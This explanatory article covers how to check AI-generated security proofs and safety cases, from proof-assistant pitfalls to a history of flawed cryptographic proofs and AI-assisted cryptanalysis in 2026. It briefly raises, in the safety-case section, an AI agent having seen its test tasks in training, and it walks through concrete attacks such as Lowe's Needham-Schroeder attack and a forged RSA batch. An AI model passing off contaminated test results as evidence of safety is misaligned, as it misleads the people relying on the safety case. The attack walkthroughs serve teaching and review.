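# Checking AI-generated security and safety arguments before relying on them

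## What a security or safety argument contains

A security argument is reasoning meant to show that a stated adversary cannot achieve a stated goal against a system. A typical conclusion is that someone who can read and alter every message on a network cannot learn the key that two phones have agreed on. A safety argument is reasoning, usually from tests and engineering evidence, meant to show that a system's risk of harm is acceptably low. Aviation regulators read safety arguments about flight software, and a company may write one about a language model it wants to release.

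Most people who rely on security and safety arguments never redo the work behind them. An engineer picks an encryption scheme because a paper contains a proof for it, and a manager approves a release because a document concludes that the risk is tolerable. Language models now draft such proofs and documents in fluent prose that gives readers little indication of whether the reasoning is correct. To judge a draft, a reviewer must know its parts, since one can be flawed even when all the others are sound.

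### The parts of a security argument

Cryptographers call the mathematical side of this work "provable security". Koblitz and Menezes (2019) review fifteen years of their own critiques of the field in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*. They divide a security argument into a protocol description, definitions, assumptions and a proof, ideally followed by an interpretation of the theorem.

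The protocol description sets out how the honest parties choose parameters, generate keys and check what they receive. Omissions are easy to miss. For example, if the description has Bob send Alice an element of a certain mathematical group, the proof may assume that he does, but Alice cannot know this unless the protocol makes her test what she receives.

The definitions include the threat model, which describes what the adversary can do and what counts as success. A threat model for encryption might give the adversary a running time t and q queries, which are requests that honest users will answer. The adversary succeeds if, with probability at least 1/2 + ε, it can tell which of two messages a user encrypted. Random guessing would be right with probability 1/2. Real attackers are not limited to what the model allows. For instance, they may learn something about the key by timing how long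 a device takes to reject a bad message.

An assumption is a claim that the argument relies on without proving. Some assumptions are conjectures, such as that factoring large integers is hard. Others are idealizations. For example, many proofs treat a hash function, which condenses a message into a short string of fixed length, as a random function, although real hash functions are fixed, public algorithms.

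The proof then shows that if the adversary achieves its goal, at least one of the assumptions is false. The last step is to tell practitioners exactly what the theorem guarantees. A marketing page can misstate this even when the mathematics is correct.

Koblitz and Menezes prefer to call a security proof an "argument". They observe that most people think of a proof as certain and too technical for an outsider to read, but of an argument as something an educated person can try to follow and perhaps question. They do not dismiss proofs. A proof requires its authors to be precise and rules out whole classes of attack, so testers can spend their time on the remaining attacks and on the assumptions.

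### A signature scheme for one bit

A digital signature lets anyone check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. One of the simplest schemes, designed by Leslie Lamport in the 1970s, can sign a single bit, such as 0 for "refuse the payment" or 1 for "approve it". It needs a one-way function f, which means that f(x) is easy to compute from x, but given f(x) for a random x, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces it. The signer picks two random secrets, x0 and x1, and publishes y0 = f(x0) and y1 = f(x1). The signer then reveals x0 to sign 0, or x1 to sign 1. Anyone can check the signature by applying f to the revealed value and comparing the result with the corresponding published value.

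In the threat model, a forger sees y0 and y1, asks for the signature on one bit of its choice, and wins if it then produces a valid signature on the other bit. Its advantage is its probability of winning, taken over the random choice of keys and any coin flips along the way. The chapter *Digital Signatures* also defines the advantage of a whole scheme, as the highest success probability of any forger within fixed limits on time and queries. When the adversary only has to guess between two possibilities, cryptographers usually measure advantage by how far its success probability exceeds one half.

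The proof assumes only that f is one-way. It is a reduction, which shows that any successful attack on the protocol could be turned into a solution to a problem assumed to be hard. Here, that problem is to find an input that f maps to y, given y = f(x) for a random, unknown x. Suppose some forger wins with probability ε. An algorithm called the inverter can use that forger as follows.

1. The inverter flips a coin to choose a bit c, and publishes y as the public value for c.
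2. For the other bit it picks a secret itself and publishes the matching value, as an honest signer would.
3. It runs the forger on these two public values and waits for the forger's request.
4. If the forger wants a signature on c, the inverter gives up, because it does not know that secret. If the forger wants the other bit, the inverter hands over the secret it picked.
5. The forger must now forge a signature on c. Any valid forgery is an input that f maps to y, which is what the inverter was looking for.

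Both public values are f of a random secret, so the forger cannot tell which one is the challenge. The inverter therefore gets past step 4 half the time, whatever the forger's strategy, and succeeds overall with probability ε/2 in roughly the forger's running time. This implies the security theorem, which states that if no algorithm can invert f with probability above δ in that time, then no forger has an advantage above 2δ. *Computer-Aided Cryptographic Proofs* (Barthe, Grégoire and Zanella-Béguelin, 2012) describes the field's typical theorem in the same form, relating an adversary against the scheme to an adversary against the assumption.

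The factor of 2 grows with the length of the message. To sign a 256-bit message, the signer can use 256 pairs of secrets, one for each bit. The inverter must then guess where to place y among 512 public values, and the bound rises from 2δ to 512δ. If δ is 2^-128, the bound is 2^-119, which is still negligible. A reduction that lost a factor of 2^100 would give a bound of 2^-28, or about one chance in 270 million, which is poor protection for a payment network's key. Koblitz and Menezes call this loss a tightness gap and warn that a large one can make a correct theorem meaningless at the key sizes people use.

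The example also shows why interpretation is a separate part of the argument. The theorem covers only one signature per key pair. A signer who signs 0 and later signs 1 with the same keys has revealed both secrets, and anyone can then sign either bit. An engineer who had read only the words "provably secure signature scheme" could make that mistake even though the proof is correct.

### Proofs that a computer checks

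A proof assistant is a program that checks each step of a formal proof. Well-known examples are Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and EasyCrypt, which specializes in cryptography. Proof assistants are one kind of mechanized verifier, along with protocol analysers and program verifiers. The user writes a proof script, a sequence of commands called tactics, which the program works through. Ma, Tsai and colleagues (2026) stress in *ShannonProver* that such a script is much more than a line-by-line translation of a proof on paper. Where a cryptographer writes that two situations are indistinguishable to the adversary, the script has to spell out both as explicit programs and reason about their equivalence.

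The kernel is the small core of a proof assistant that decides whether to accept a proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checkers, describes Lean's kernel as the minimum machinery for building and checking expressions in Lean's logic. Code outside the kernel can have bugs, and a tactic or language model can search for a proof by any method, because a proof counts only once the kernel has accepted it. The user still has to trust the logic, the kernel's code and the computer it runs on. These make up the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the verifier's acceptance to be reliable. When a theorem is about a program and someone compiles and runs that program, the trusted base also includes the compiler.

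A specification is the exact statement to be proved, including every definition it uses. No kernel can check whether it is the statement somebody intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, a^n + b^n is different from c^n. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 refutes the statement. That error would be noticed, because no proof of a false statement will pass. An error that makes the statement true but weaker than intended is harder to notice. If the specification of the one-bit scheme did not let the forger ask for a signature, the theorem would be true and the kernel would accept its proof, but the result would cover only forgers who have never seen a signature. Faithfulness is the agreement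 in meaning between a formal statement and the ordinary-language claim it stands for, and a person has to judge it. In a cryptographic development, the specification contains the protocol description, the threat model and the assumptions, which are most of what Koblitz and Menezes ask a reader to examine.

An admitted step is one that the user has told the verifier to accept without proof. In Lean the command for this is "sorry", which Mathlib Manual's *Control flow* describes as a temporary placeholder that triggers a warning. In Rocq, formerly named Coq, it is "Admitted", which, according to Coq's *Proof handling*, gives up the proof and declares the goal an axiom. These commands are useful for sketching a long proof, but they are a problem if one remains in the finished work, perhaps in a file that the main theorem imports. Lean's editor will then still show its marks of approval beside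 the main theorem, as The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* points out, although a separate command lists every axiom on which the theorem depends.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured document that supports a safety claim with sub-claims and evidence. Engineers write one for questions that a reduction cannot settle, such as whether a train's brakes will hold on a wet track or whether a language model will help a stranger write malware. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms used safety cases long before AI developers adopted them.

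Suppose a company wants an AI agent to maintain its payroll software. The top claim might be that the agent will cause less than one serious payroll failure a year. Two sub-claims could support it. The first is that the agent rarely makes a harmful change, and the second is that staff can restore the previous day's data before anyone misses a payment. Test results would support the first, and the record of a restoration drill would support the second.

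The claim in a safety case can be wrong even if all the evidence is accurate, whereas a valid proof with true premises guarantees its conclusion. Suppose an agent completes 300 test tasks without making a harmful change. An agent that does harm on one task in a hundred would pass that test about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05, so a clean record does little to show that the true rate is one in ten thousand. Even this calculation is informative only if the test tasks resemble the real ones. A reviewer who discovers that the agent had seen the tasks in training has found a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in a safety case. Discoveries like this can weaken a safety case at any time, but they can't make a valid proof invalid.

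Security proofs depend on evidence only for their assumptions. For example, cryptographers trust that factoring is hard on ordinary computers largely because attempts to do it fast have failed for a long time. Like the payroll agent's clean tests, that record is evidence rather than proof, and a new algorithm could end it.

### Why checking has become pressing

Cryptographers worried that too few people were carefully checking proofs well before language models could write them. In *A plausible approach to computer-aided cryptographic proofs*, Halevi (2005) warned that "we generate more proofs than we carefully verify", and that some published proofs were wrong as a result. He wanted software to handle the mundane parts of writing and checking proofs. In *Computer-aided security proofs for the working cryptographer*, Barthe, Grégoire and colleagues (2011) cite his warning along with Bellare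 and Rogaway's view that many proofs in the field had become "essentially unverifiable".

At that time a person had to write every proof, which limited how many there were. Ma and colleagues repeat Halevi's remark and consider it more pressing today. They report that experts once took a few person-weeks to produce a machine-checked proof for the encryption scheme MEE-CBC, and they estimate a few person-months for another scheme, ChaCha20-Poly1305. Ma and colleagues' system of language-model agents produced complete proofs in 2 hours and about 5 hours, respectively. A human expert still wrote the specifications, so the part that needs human judgment is no faster to produce or check.

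The largest single release of AI-generated results so far was in pure mathematics and theoretical computer science. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers, in 372 groups, from an unreleased internal model that it had given about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. A referee who gave each paper one week would need almost fourteen years to review them all.

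By Xena's count, around 45% of the papers in OpenAI's release came with some Lean code. Three papers that had none have since been retracted because of a sign error. OpenAI had cautioned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release. Papers with Lean code also need checking. The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommends its strictest checks for them.

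### The order of the checks

It makes sense to check the claim first, because a correct proof of the wrong claim does not help the person who has to act on it. Some arguments will not need every check. A safety case may contain nothing that a proof assistant could verify, and a proof may concern an abstract protocol that no deployed system uses yet.

1. Read the claim, and decide whether it is the one the decision needs.
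2. Follow the reasoning step by step and look for gaps.
3. Bring in second reviewers, human or AI, who may catch what one reader missed.
4. Put the argument through a mechanized verifier, if the stakes justify the work of formalization.
5. Audit the verifier's result for admitted steps, extra axioms and unfaithful definitions.
6. Compare the proved model with the deployed system.
7. Examine the evidence behind whatever the argument does not prove.
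8. Decide how far to rely on the argument, and for which uses.

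## Where published security proofs have gone wrong

Koblitz and Menezes compiled a table of ten major security proofs in which other researchers later found errors. The proofs concern practically important protocols for purposes such as public-key encryption, signatures, key agreement and message authentication. Seven appeared in the proceedings of Crypto and Eurocrypt, two of the field's most prestigious conferences. By the dates in the table, the paper explaining the error came two to eleven years after the paper with the proof, with a median delay of seven and a half years. Koblitz and Menezes also list 35 other protocols or types of protocol whose proofs had flaws.

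A reviewer who knows where these proofs failed can check the same places in new arguments. Several of the errors were in the protocol description or the threat model, which a careful reader can examine without following all of the mathematics.

### What a flaw can lead to

An error in a proof removes the guarantee, but the protocol may still be secure. Koblitz and Menezes distinguish four outcomes.

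1. Someone repairs the proof or finds another proof of the same result, perhaps after a small change to the protocol.
2. Someone proves a weaker theorem, with stronger assumptions or a larger tightness gap.
3. Nobody finds a satisfactory reduction, but a convincing informal argument seems to rule out the same attacks.
4. A realistic attack shows that the theorem was false.

Mridul Nandi of the Indian Statistical Institute and his coauthors have found flaws in published proofs, with widely varying outcomes. Several of the flaws concern message authentication codes, short tags that let a receiver detect tampering. The proof for one such code, EMAC, could be repaired. The proof for another, CBC-MAC, could also be repaired, but with a looser bound. The designers of the encryption scheme POEx fixed their proof by defining a stronger kind of hash function, but did not give a practical example of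 one. XLS, a method for encrypting messages of awkward lengths, was completely insecure and was withdrawn as a result.

When someone finds an error in a security proof, nobody can tell at first whether it means a real attack exists. Koblitz and Menezes advise people to assume that it does until someone shows otherwise. They also object to colleagues who call proofs essential but treat errors in them as unimportant.

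### Adversaries that the model leaves out

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol for two people to confirm each other's identity over a network. It has three messages, not counting the steps that fetch public keys.

1. Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh random number, encrypted with Bob's public key.
2. Bob sends back Alice's number and a fresh one of his own, encrypted with Alice's public key.
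3. Alice returns Bob's number, encrypted with Bob's public key.

The protocol looks sound because only Bob can read Alice's number and only Alice can read Bob's. In 1989 Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham published a formal logic for authentication. They used it to analyse this protocol and reached the intended conclusions.

In 1995, Gavin Lowe published an attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key protocol, which was then 17 years old. Suppose Alice starts a conversation with Mallory, a registered but dishonest user. Mallory decrypts her first message, which contains a random number, then encrypts it again for Bob and sends it on. Bob believes that Alice has contacted him, and replies with her number and one of his own, encrypted for Alice. Mallory cannot read this reply, but passes it to Alice, who takes it for Mallory's answer and returns Bob's number encrypted for Mallory. Mallory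 can now use that number to impersonate Alice to Bob.

Mallory doesn't break any encryption in this attack. The earlier reasoning failed because it assumed that every participant in the protocol was honest. Lowe repaired the protocol by adding Bob's name to the second message. Alice expects a reply from Mallory, so she would see the wrong name and stop. In 1996 Lowe showed that FDR, a program that searches the possible runs of a small system, could find the attack on the original protocol. It found no attack on the repaired one.

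A similar omission invalidated a proof in the style of modern cryptography. Choo, Boyd and Hitchcock examined a 2003 protocol for agreeing on a conference key, which Boyd had co-designed, in *Errors in Computational Complexity Proofs for Protocols*. The initiator encrypts a random number for each of the other participants, then signs the ciphertexts together with the list of participants. An adversary can intercept this message, replace the signature with its own, and send the same ciphertexts on under its own name. If it then relays the replies, everyone computes the same key, but the initiator and the others disagree about who shares it.

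The adversary does not learn the key directly but can still profit from the confusion. If the initiator sends the group electronic cash under that key, the recipients will credit the deposit to the adversary. The attack also counts as a break in the formal threat model, because that model lets the adversary ask for the keys of unrelated conversations, and here an apparently unrelated conversation has the same key.

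The threat model allowed the adversary to corrupt users, meaning to take over their secrets. However, the proof assumed that the whole system had the same number of users as the conference. With three participants, there was no fourth user to corrupt, so the proof did not cover attacks that need an outsider's signing key.

Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published OAEP, a method of preparing messages for encryption with RSA, in 1994. Cryptographers widely believed that their paper proved OAEP secure against an adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack, in which the adversary sees a target ciphertext and can then obtain the decryption of any other ciphertext. Seven years later, Victor Shoup noticed that the paper's reasoning covered only adversaries that make all their decryption requests before they see the target.

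Shoup also gave strong evidence that no standard reduction could close the gap for every function that OAEP was meant to work with. Other cryptographers then used a special property of RSA to prove the result for that function, though with a looser bound. Engineers could therefore keep using OAEP with RSA, but the general theorem no longer had a valid proof. Koblitz and Menezes quote four researchers who wrote in response that "proofs also need time to be validated through public discussion".

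### Checks missing from the protocol

In 2005 Hugo Krawczyk published HMQV, a variant of the established key-agreement protocol MQV, with a security proof, which MQV had lacked. To make the protocol faster, he left out a step in which each party checks that the public key it has received is valid, because his proof did not seem to need it. But MQV's designers had added that step to stop a known attack, in which a dishonest party sends a specially chosen value and learns about the other side's secret from what happens next. In 2007 Menezes, a co-designer of MQV, published flaws in the proof, and some versions of HMQV turned out to be vulnerable to the old attack. When a new protocol modifies an old one, a reviewer should ask why each missing step was there.

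Choo and colleagues found a missing instruction in a component that Bellare, Ran Canetti and Krawczyk published in 1998, which designers use to add authentication to other protocols. Alice sends Bob an encrypted one-time key, and Bob uses it to compute a tag that shows his message is genuine. The missing instruction is for Bob to erase the key before he sends the tag. In the threat model, the adversary can read the temporary memory of any session except the one it is attacking. The adversary can therefore pass Alice's encrypted key to Bob in a different session, read the key from his memory there, and forge a tag.

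The failed step was in the reduction, which has to simulate the honest users well enough that the adversary behaves as it would in a real attack. In the one-bit signature scheme, for example, the inverter had to answer the forger's request for a signature. In the 1998 proof, the simulated Bob could not hand over a key that the reduction did not know, so the simulation failed exactly when the adversary was about to succeed. Requiring Bob to erase the key fixes the component, but other researchers had already built protocols on it, and those protocols inherited the flaw.

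In another of Choo and colleagues' case studies, the protocol needed a one-symbol correction. Markus Jakobsson and David Pointcheval designed it for low-power devices. A server sends the device a challenge e, and the device answers with t − e·x, where x is its long-term secret and t is a fresh random number that hides x. The description allowed e to be 0, which makes the answer t. An adversary posing as the server can send 0, learn t, and present the device's half of the conversation to the real server as its own. Changing 0 ≤ e to 0 < e fixes the flaw.

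The remaining case is a protocol by Duncan Wong and Agnes Chan, whose proof was only sketched and contained no simulation. An adversary could alter messages in transit and still have both sides accept the same key, which violated the stated goal of mutual authentication. From the four cases, Choo and colleagues identify three places where protocol proofs are likely to fail: a model that does not fit the setting, requests that the simulation mishandles, and missing simulations.

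### A theorem with an unstated condition

Checking many RSA signatures one by one is slow. In 1998 Bellare, Juan Garay and Tal Rabin published a shortcut called screening, which checks a whole batch at once. An RSA public key consists of a modulus n and an exponent e. A signature s on a message M is valid if s^e = h(M) modulo n, where h is a hash function. Screening multiplies all the signatures together, multiplies all the hashes together, and tests a single equation:

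(s1 · s2 · … · sk)^e = h(M1) · h(M2) · … · h(Mk) modulo n

A batch can pass even if some of its signatures are invalid. The theorem was supposed to guarantee only that the signer had at some time signed every message in the batch.

Koblitz and Menezes describe a simple attack for e = 3. The adversary has a batch with a genuine pair (M, s) and wants to slip in a message M′ that the signer has never signed. It replaces s with h(M′) · s, and adds three copies of M′, each with the number 1 as its signature. If the batch contained only the one genuine pair, the left side of the equation becomes

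(h(M′) · s · 1 · 1 · 1)^3 = h(M′)^3 · s^3 = h(M′)^3 · h(M)

and the right side becomes h(M) · h(M′) · h(M′) · h(M′), which is the same number. Any other genuine pairs multiply both sides equally, so a larger batch passes too.

For example, let n = 33, h(M) = 8 and h(M′) = 5, with public exponent 3. The genuine signature on M is 2, because 2^3 = 8. The forged batch contains M once and M′ three times, with the signatures 10, 1, 1 and 1. It passes the check because the cube of the product of the signatures, 10^3 = 1000, equals the product of the hashes, 8 · 5 · 5 · 5 = 1000. The adversary doesn't need to find the signer's real signature on M′, which would be 14.

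The proof implicitly assumed that all messages in a batch are distinct, although the security definition did not require this. The assumption matters because the reduction must extract a cube root of h(M′), which is hard to compute, from a forged batch. If M′ appears once, dividing the product of the batch's signatures by the genuine signatures on the other messages leaves that cube root. If M′ appears three times, the same division leaves a cube root of h(M′)^3, which is h(M′) itself, and anyone can compute that. In the toy example the division is 10/2 = 5.

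The theorem becomes true if the definition requires distinct messages, but software that uses screening must then enforce that condition. A payment processor might well receive three identical orders in one batch without finding them suspicious. Bellare and two other colleagues later argued that such restrictions on a related kind of signature rule out interesting applications and make schemes easy to misuse. A reviewer can often find an unstated condition by testing the theorem on degenerate inputs, such as a repeated message, a zero or an empty list.

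A proof can also fail by applying a correct lemma where its conditions don't hold. In 2004, Rogaway published OCB2, a scheme that encrypts messages and protects them from tampering, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it as a standard in 2009. The security proof relied on a lemma about a component with two modes. The lemma holds only if nobody uses both modes with the same index value, but an adversary that combined encryption and decryption requests could make OCB2 break this rule. In 2018, Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed that this allowed practical forgeries, and other researchers soon extended the attack to recover encrypted messages. ISO then removed OCB2 from its standard.

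### Probabilities that the proof gets wrong

GCM, which protects much of the traffic on the web, does the same job as OCB2. David McGrew and John Viega published its proof in 2004. The sender gives each message a nonce, a number that must never be reused, and GCM derives the starting value of a counter from it. Security fails if the counter takes the same value for two different messages. GCM uses the nonce directly when it is 96 bits long, as it usually is, and hashes nonces of any other length first. The proof gave an upper limit on the probability that counter values would collide when nonces are hashed.

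In 2012 Iwata, Ohashi and Minematsu showed that the proven bound on an attacker's chance of success against the encryption mode GCM was too low. GCM's counter uses ordinary addition, with carries, but its hash uses arithmetic without carries, so there can be more collisions than the proof had counted. Their corrected bound was about 2^22 (four million) times larger, and later work reduced that factor to 32. The error did not lead to a practical attack, and it did not affect GCM with the usual 96-bit nonces.

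Two more recent errors came to light while the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was choosing algorithms to withstand quantum computers. NIST opened its competition in 2016 and in 2022 selected four algorithms, including the signature schemes Dilithium and SPHINCS+. Proofs for both schemes had gaps despite years of public scrutiny.

To sign a message m, Dilithium picks a random value w, hashes w and m to get a challenge c, and computes a response from c and the secret key. Some responses would reveal information about the key, so the signer discards them and starts again with a new w. A reduction has no secret key, so it makes up w, c and an acceptable response together, then sets the hash of w and m to c. It can do this because the proof treats the hash function as a random table that the reduction fills in.

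Barbosa, Barthe and colleagues, in *Fixing and Mechanizing the Security Proof of Fiat-Shamir with Aborts and Dilithium*, found that leaving discarded signing attempts out of the simulation slightly changes the table. A real signer's discarded attempts also set entries in the table, and those entries contain challenges that lead to rejection. The simulation sets only the entries for accepted attempts, so anyone who later looks up a discarded one gets a fresh random challenge, which may be acceptable. This biases the simulated table slightly towards acceptable challenges, and a proof has to bound the effect on the adversary's chances. Papers from 2012 and 2018 both missed the bias, but the 2012 paper's bound was still correct because its analysis was loose enough to cover the loss.

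Researchers found the gap when they tried to formalize a version of the 2018 proof. The team behind that proof confirmed it, and there seemed to be no simple patch. Barbosa and colleagues wrote a new proof, in which the simulation at first sets table entries for rejected attempts too, and a separate step bounds the effect of removing them. The new bound is weaker than the one claimed in 2018, but Dilithium's parameters had enough slack to reach the intended security level anyway. Another team independently found and fixed the same gap. Lee (2023), one of Barbosa's coauthors, warned on NIST's public forum that many more papers might be affected, because other schemes use the same signing method.

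SPHINCS+ builds its signatures from hash chains. The signer starts with a secret value and applies a hash function repeatedly, and the last value in the chain is public. A signature reveals a value partway along the chain, at a position that depends on the message. Anyone can check the signature by hashing forward from that value and comparing the result with the public one. A forger has to work backwards to an earlier value.

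The simplest reduction places its challenge somewhere in a chain and succeeds only if the adversary asks for a signature at a convenient position. As in the one-bit scheme, this guessing makes the bound worse. A 2019 proof avoided the loss with a reduction that has the whole chain and can answer any request. If a forger produces an earlier value, the reduction succeeds only if that value differs from the one it already has. The two values are then different inputs with the same hash, which are supposed to be hard to find.

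In 2020 Mikhail Kudinov, Evgeniy Kiktenko and Aleksey Fedorov pointed out that the argument for why the two values would probably differ does not apply to inputs that are themselves outputs of the hash function, as every value in a chain after the first is. *Recovering the tight security proof of SPHINCS+* (Hülsing and Kudinov, 2022) explains that nobody could turn the flaw into an attack. The older proof still held, but its loss from guessing made it too weak to justify the parameters that SPHINCS+ uses.

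Hülsing and Kudinov recovered nearly the whole result. They observed that SPHINCS+ uses these chains only to sign values that the honest signer has generated. The reduction can therefore obtain the values it will have to sign before it publishes the key, instead of guessing them. The new bound is usually 16 times worse than the original claim, a loss of four bits of security. Barbosa, Dupressoir and colleagues, in *A Tight Security Proof for SPHINCS+, Formally Verified*, later checked a reconstructed version of this proof in EasyCrypt. They note that the original error had also invalidated the tight proof for XMSS, a related scheme that NIST had already standardized. In XMSS the adversary can influence what the chains sign, so the repair did not apply directly and XMSS needed a separate proof.

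### The case for proofs

OAEP, GCM, Dilithium and SPHINCS+ each had a security proof that turned out to be wrong. Their security bounds became weaker, but no practical attacks followed. This suggests that the designs were good more than that the proofs were, since people relied on the published arguments for years while they were invalid. OCB2 was broken even though it had also been standardized.

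Still, writing a proof can improve a design. Koblitz and Menezes point out that an obstacle in constructing a reduction may reveal a point of attack, and that changing the protocol can then remove both the obstacle and the weakness. They also caution that changes made only to get a proof through can complicate a protocol and introduce new weaknesses outside the threat model. Choo and colleagues broke four protocols that had claimed proofs, but they still call proofs invaluable. A proof's precision also helps people look for errors in it. Kudinov and his colleagues could identify the exact inference that failed, and Hülsing and Kudinov could replace it without changing SPHINCS+ itself.

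### Failures found with AI in 2026

Researchers now use language models to search the published literature for such errors. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) describes a workflow in which AI agents propose and test possible weaknesses, and a human researcher decides whether the evidence establishes a break. Eight published constructions failed at their stated parameters or claims. The workflow found no attack on three other targets, but they supported narrower guarantees than a casual reading would suggest. In every failure, the error was in what had been built on the underlying assumption, so the agents did not need to solve the hard mathematical problems on which the schemes rest.

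In one recurring kind of error, a public operation or data encoding destroys or exposes a relation that the construction was supposed to hide. For example, if a scheme joins two strings without marking the boundary, "ab" and "c" give the same result as "a" and "bc". In the other, a simulation or parameter calculation uses a different probability distribution from the one claimed, as happened with Dilithium.

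Olejnik, who worked with Naskrecki, explains some of the cases in plain terms in *AI grinding*. One is a commitment scheme, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, whose contents nobody should be able to change after sealing. Its verification rule allows a multiplier of zero, which turns the equation being checked into 0 = 0, so the same commitment can be opened to reveal any message. A permitted zero had also broken Jakobsson and Pointcheval's protocol some 25 years earlier. Another case is a voting protocol that is meant to protect people from coercion by letting them produce fake receipts. The simulator that generates the fakes leaves a statistical pattern in them, so a coercer can tell them from real ones.

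Olejnik also describes an encryption scheme that a journal published in August 2026. He examined it that month, and the failure appeared on the day he started. The scheme hides its secrets with random noise, but an encoding step removes the noise for a whole family of noise distributions that the scheme's conditions permit. In the usual case, anyone can then compute the secret key from the public key. The claimed reduction also fails, because it does not preserve the noise distribution.

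That is much faster than the typical delay in Koblitz and Menezes's table, but these are selected successes, and Olejnik reports that the hard part is getting rid of bad ideas. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) quotes findings from CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks, including that models found an error in the published proof for the encryption scheme KINDI. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), the cryptographer Aumasson expects language models to find more errors in security proofs.

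### Errors by location

The table groups the cases by the part of the argument that failed, with a question that a reviewer can ask about each part.

| Location | What went wrong | Cases | Question for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol description | A check or an erasure is missing, or a permitted range includes a degenerate value | HMQV; the 1998 authentication component; Jakobsson–Pointcheval; the 2026 commitment scheme | What happens if a received value is zero or invalid, or if a key stays in memory? |
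| Threat model | The adversary has fewer people to corrupt, or fewer chances to make requests, than the claim implies | Needham–Schroeder; the 2003 conference protocol; OAEP | Can the adversary be a registered user or an outsider, and when can it make requests? |
| Statement of the theorem | The proof needs a condition that the statement omits | RSA screening | Does the theorem hold for repeated or empty inputs? |
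| Use of an earlier result | The result does not apply to the inputs or calls that occur in the protocol | OCB2; SPHINCS+ | Does every condition hold at the point where the proof uses the result? |
| Simulation | The simulation is absent, cannot answer a permitted request, or gives answers with the wrong distribution | Wong–Chan; the 1998 authentication component; Dilithium; the 2026 voting protocol | Can it answer every permitted request, with the right probabilities? |
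| Probability bound | The proof undercounts the ways in which security can fail | GCM | Does the count match the exact operations that the scheme performs? |

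## Checking that the claim is the one you need

The 1989 analysis of the Needham-Schroeder protocol reached the intended conclusions, but only for networks where every participant is honest. Readers who needed protection from dishonest users could have noticed this without checking any of the inferences.

This is why a reviewer should read the statement before the proof. The statement is also usually much shorter.

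### Comparing the theorem with the decision

It helps to write down the claim the decision depends on, in ordinary words, before reading the theorem. The reviewer can then list the theorem's definitions, quantifiers, threat model and excluded cases, and compare each with the written claim.

Suppose a bank wants its payment terminals to use the one-bit signature scheme described earlier to approve or refuse orders. The bank needs to know that nobody can forge a terminal's approval of an order during the five years the terminal is in service.

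| Part of the statement | What the theorem covers | What the bank needs | Does it match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | A forgery is a valid signature on a bit | A forgery is a false approval of a particular order | No. A bit does not identify an order, so a thief can reuse an old approval |
| Quantifiers | Every forger within a time limit, on average over random keys | Every thief, with the keys that the terminals really generate | Only if the terminals choose their keys at random |
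| Threat model | The forger sees the public values and one signature | A thief may open a terminal and read its memory | No |
| Excluded cases | A second signature with the same keys | A new order every few minutes | Only if the terminal uses new keys for each order |

The theorem is true and its proof takes half a page, but the bank can't rely on it for this purpose.

The order of quantifiers, phrases such as "for every" and "there is", matters. Many theorems in cryptography are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as keys get longer. A typical one states that for every efficient adversary, there is a key length beyond which the adversary's chance of success is negligible. An engineer who has already chosen a key length needs a bound for that length, which such a theorem doesn't give.

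Asymptotic results can also make an attack look more serious than it is. In November 2026, Anthropic released four papers, with Lean proofs, about the lattice problems on which several of NIST's new standards rest. The most prominent result is a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems in a running time that grows much more slowly than that of earlier attacks. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), using the algorithm against the current standards would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. The group advised organizations to continue moving to the new standards and to choose the highest security level that each application can support. News coverage nevertheless described the result as cracking advanced encryption, as Richard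 DeMillo points out in Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). People deciding whether to replace their encryption this year need to know how much computation an attack would take at today's key sizes, rather than how its running time grows.

A theorem can solve the official problem and still not answer the question that experts care about. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether they allow a flow to "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite at some point. In September 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that they do. The proof uses a specially constructed external force on the fluid. The official problem statement allows such a force, but Howlett (2026) explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts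 were interested in fluids without one. Less than two weeks after OpenAI's release, three mathematicians posted a proof that its method can't work without the force. The mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett that the Clay problem is settled but that "the most important problem is unsolved".

The difference is easy to see in the statement. OpenAI proved that some initial flow and some force together lead to blow-up. The experts wanted to know whether any initial flow blows up when the force is zero.

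### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind the Xena blog, suggests four questions to ask about AI-generated Lean code. His first is whether the Lean statement matches the informal one, and the others, about whether the code compiles and what it relies on, belong to a later check. He illustrates the first question with the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem mentioned earlier:

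`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

The symbol ∀ means "for all", ℕ is Lean's name for the natural numbers, and the arrow means "implies". The statement covers all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. It differs from the textbook theorem only in that ℕ includes 0, whereas the textbook theorem is about positive whole numbers. Excluding the counterexample a = b = c = 0 would not fix the statement, since 0^n + 5^n = 5^n is also a counterexample.

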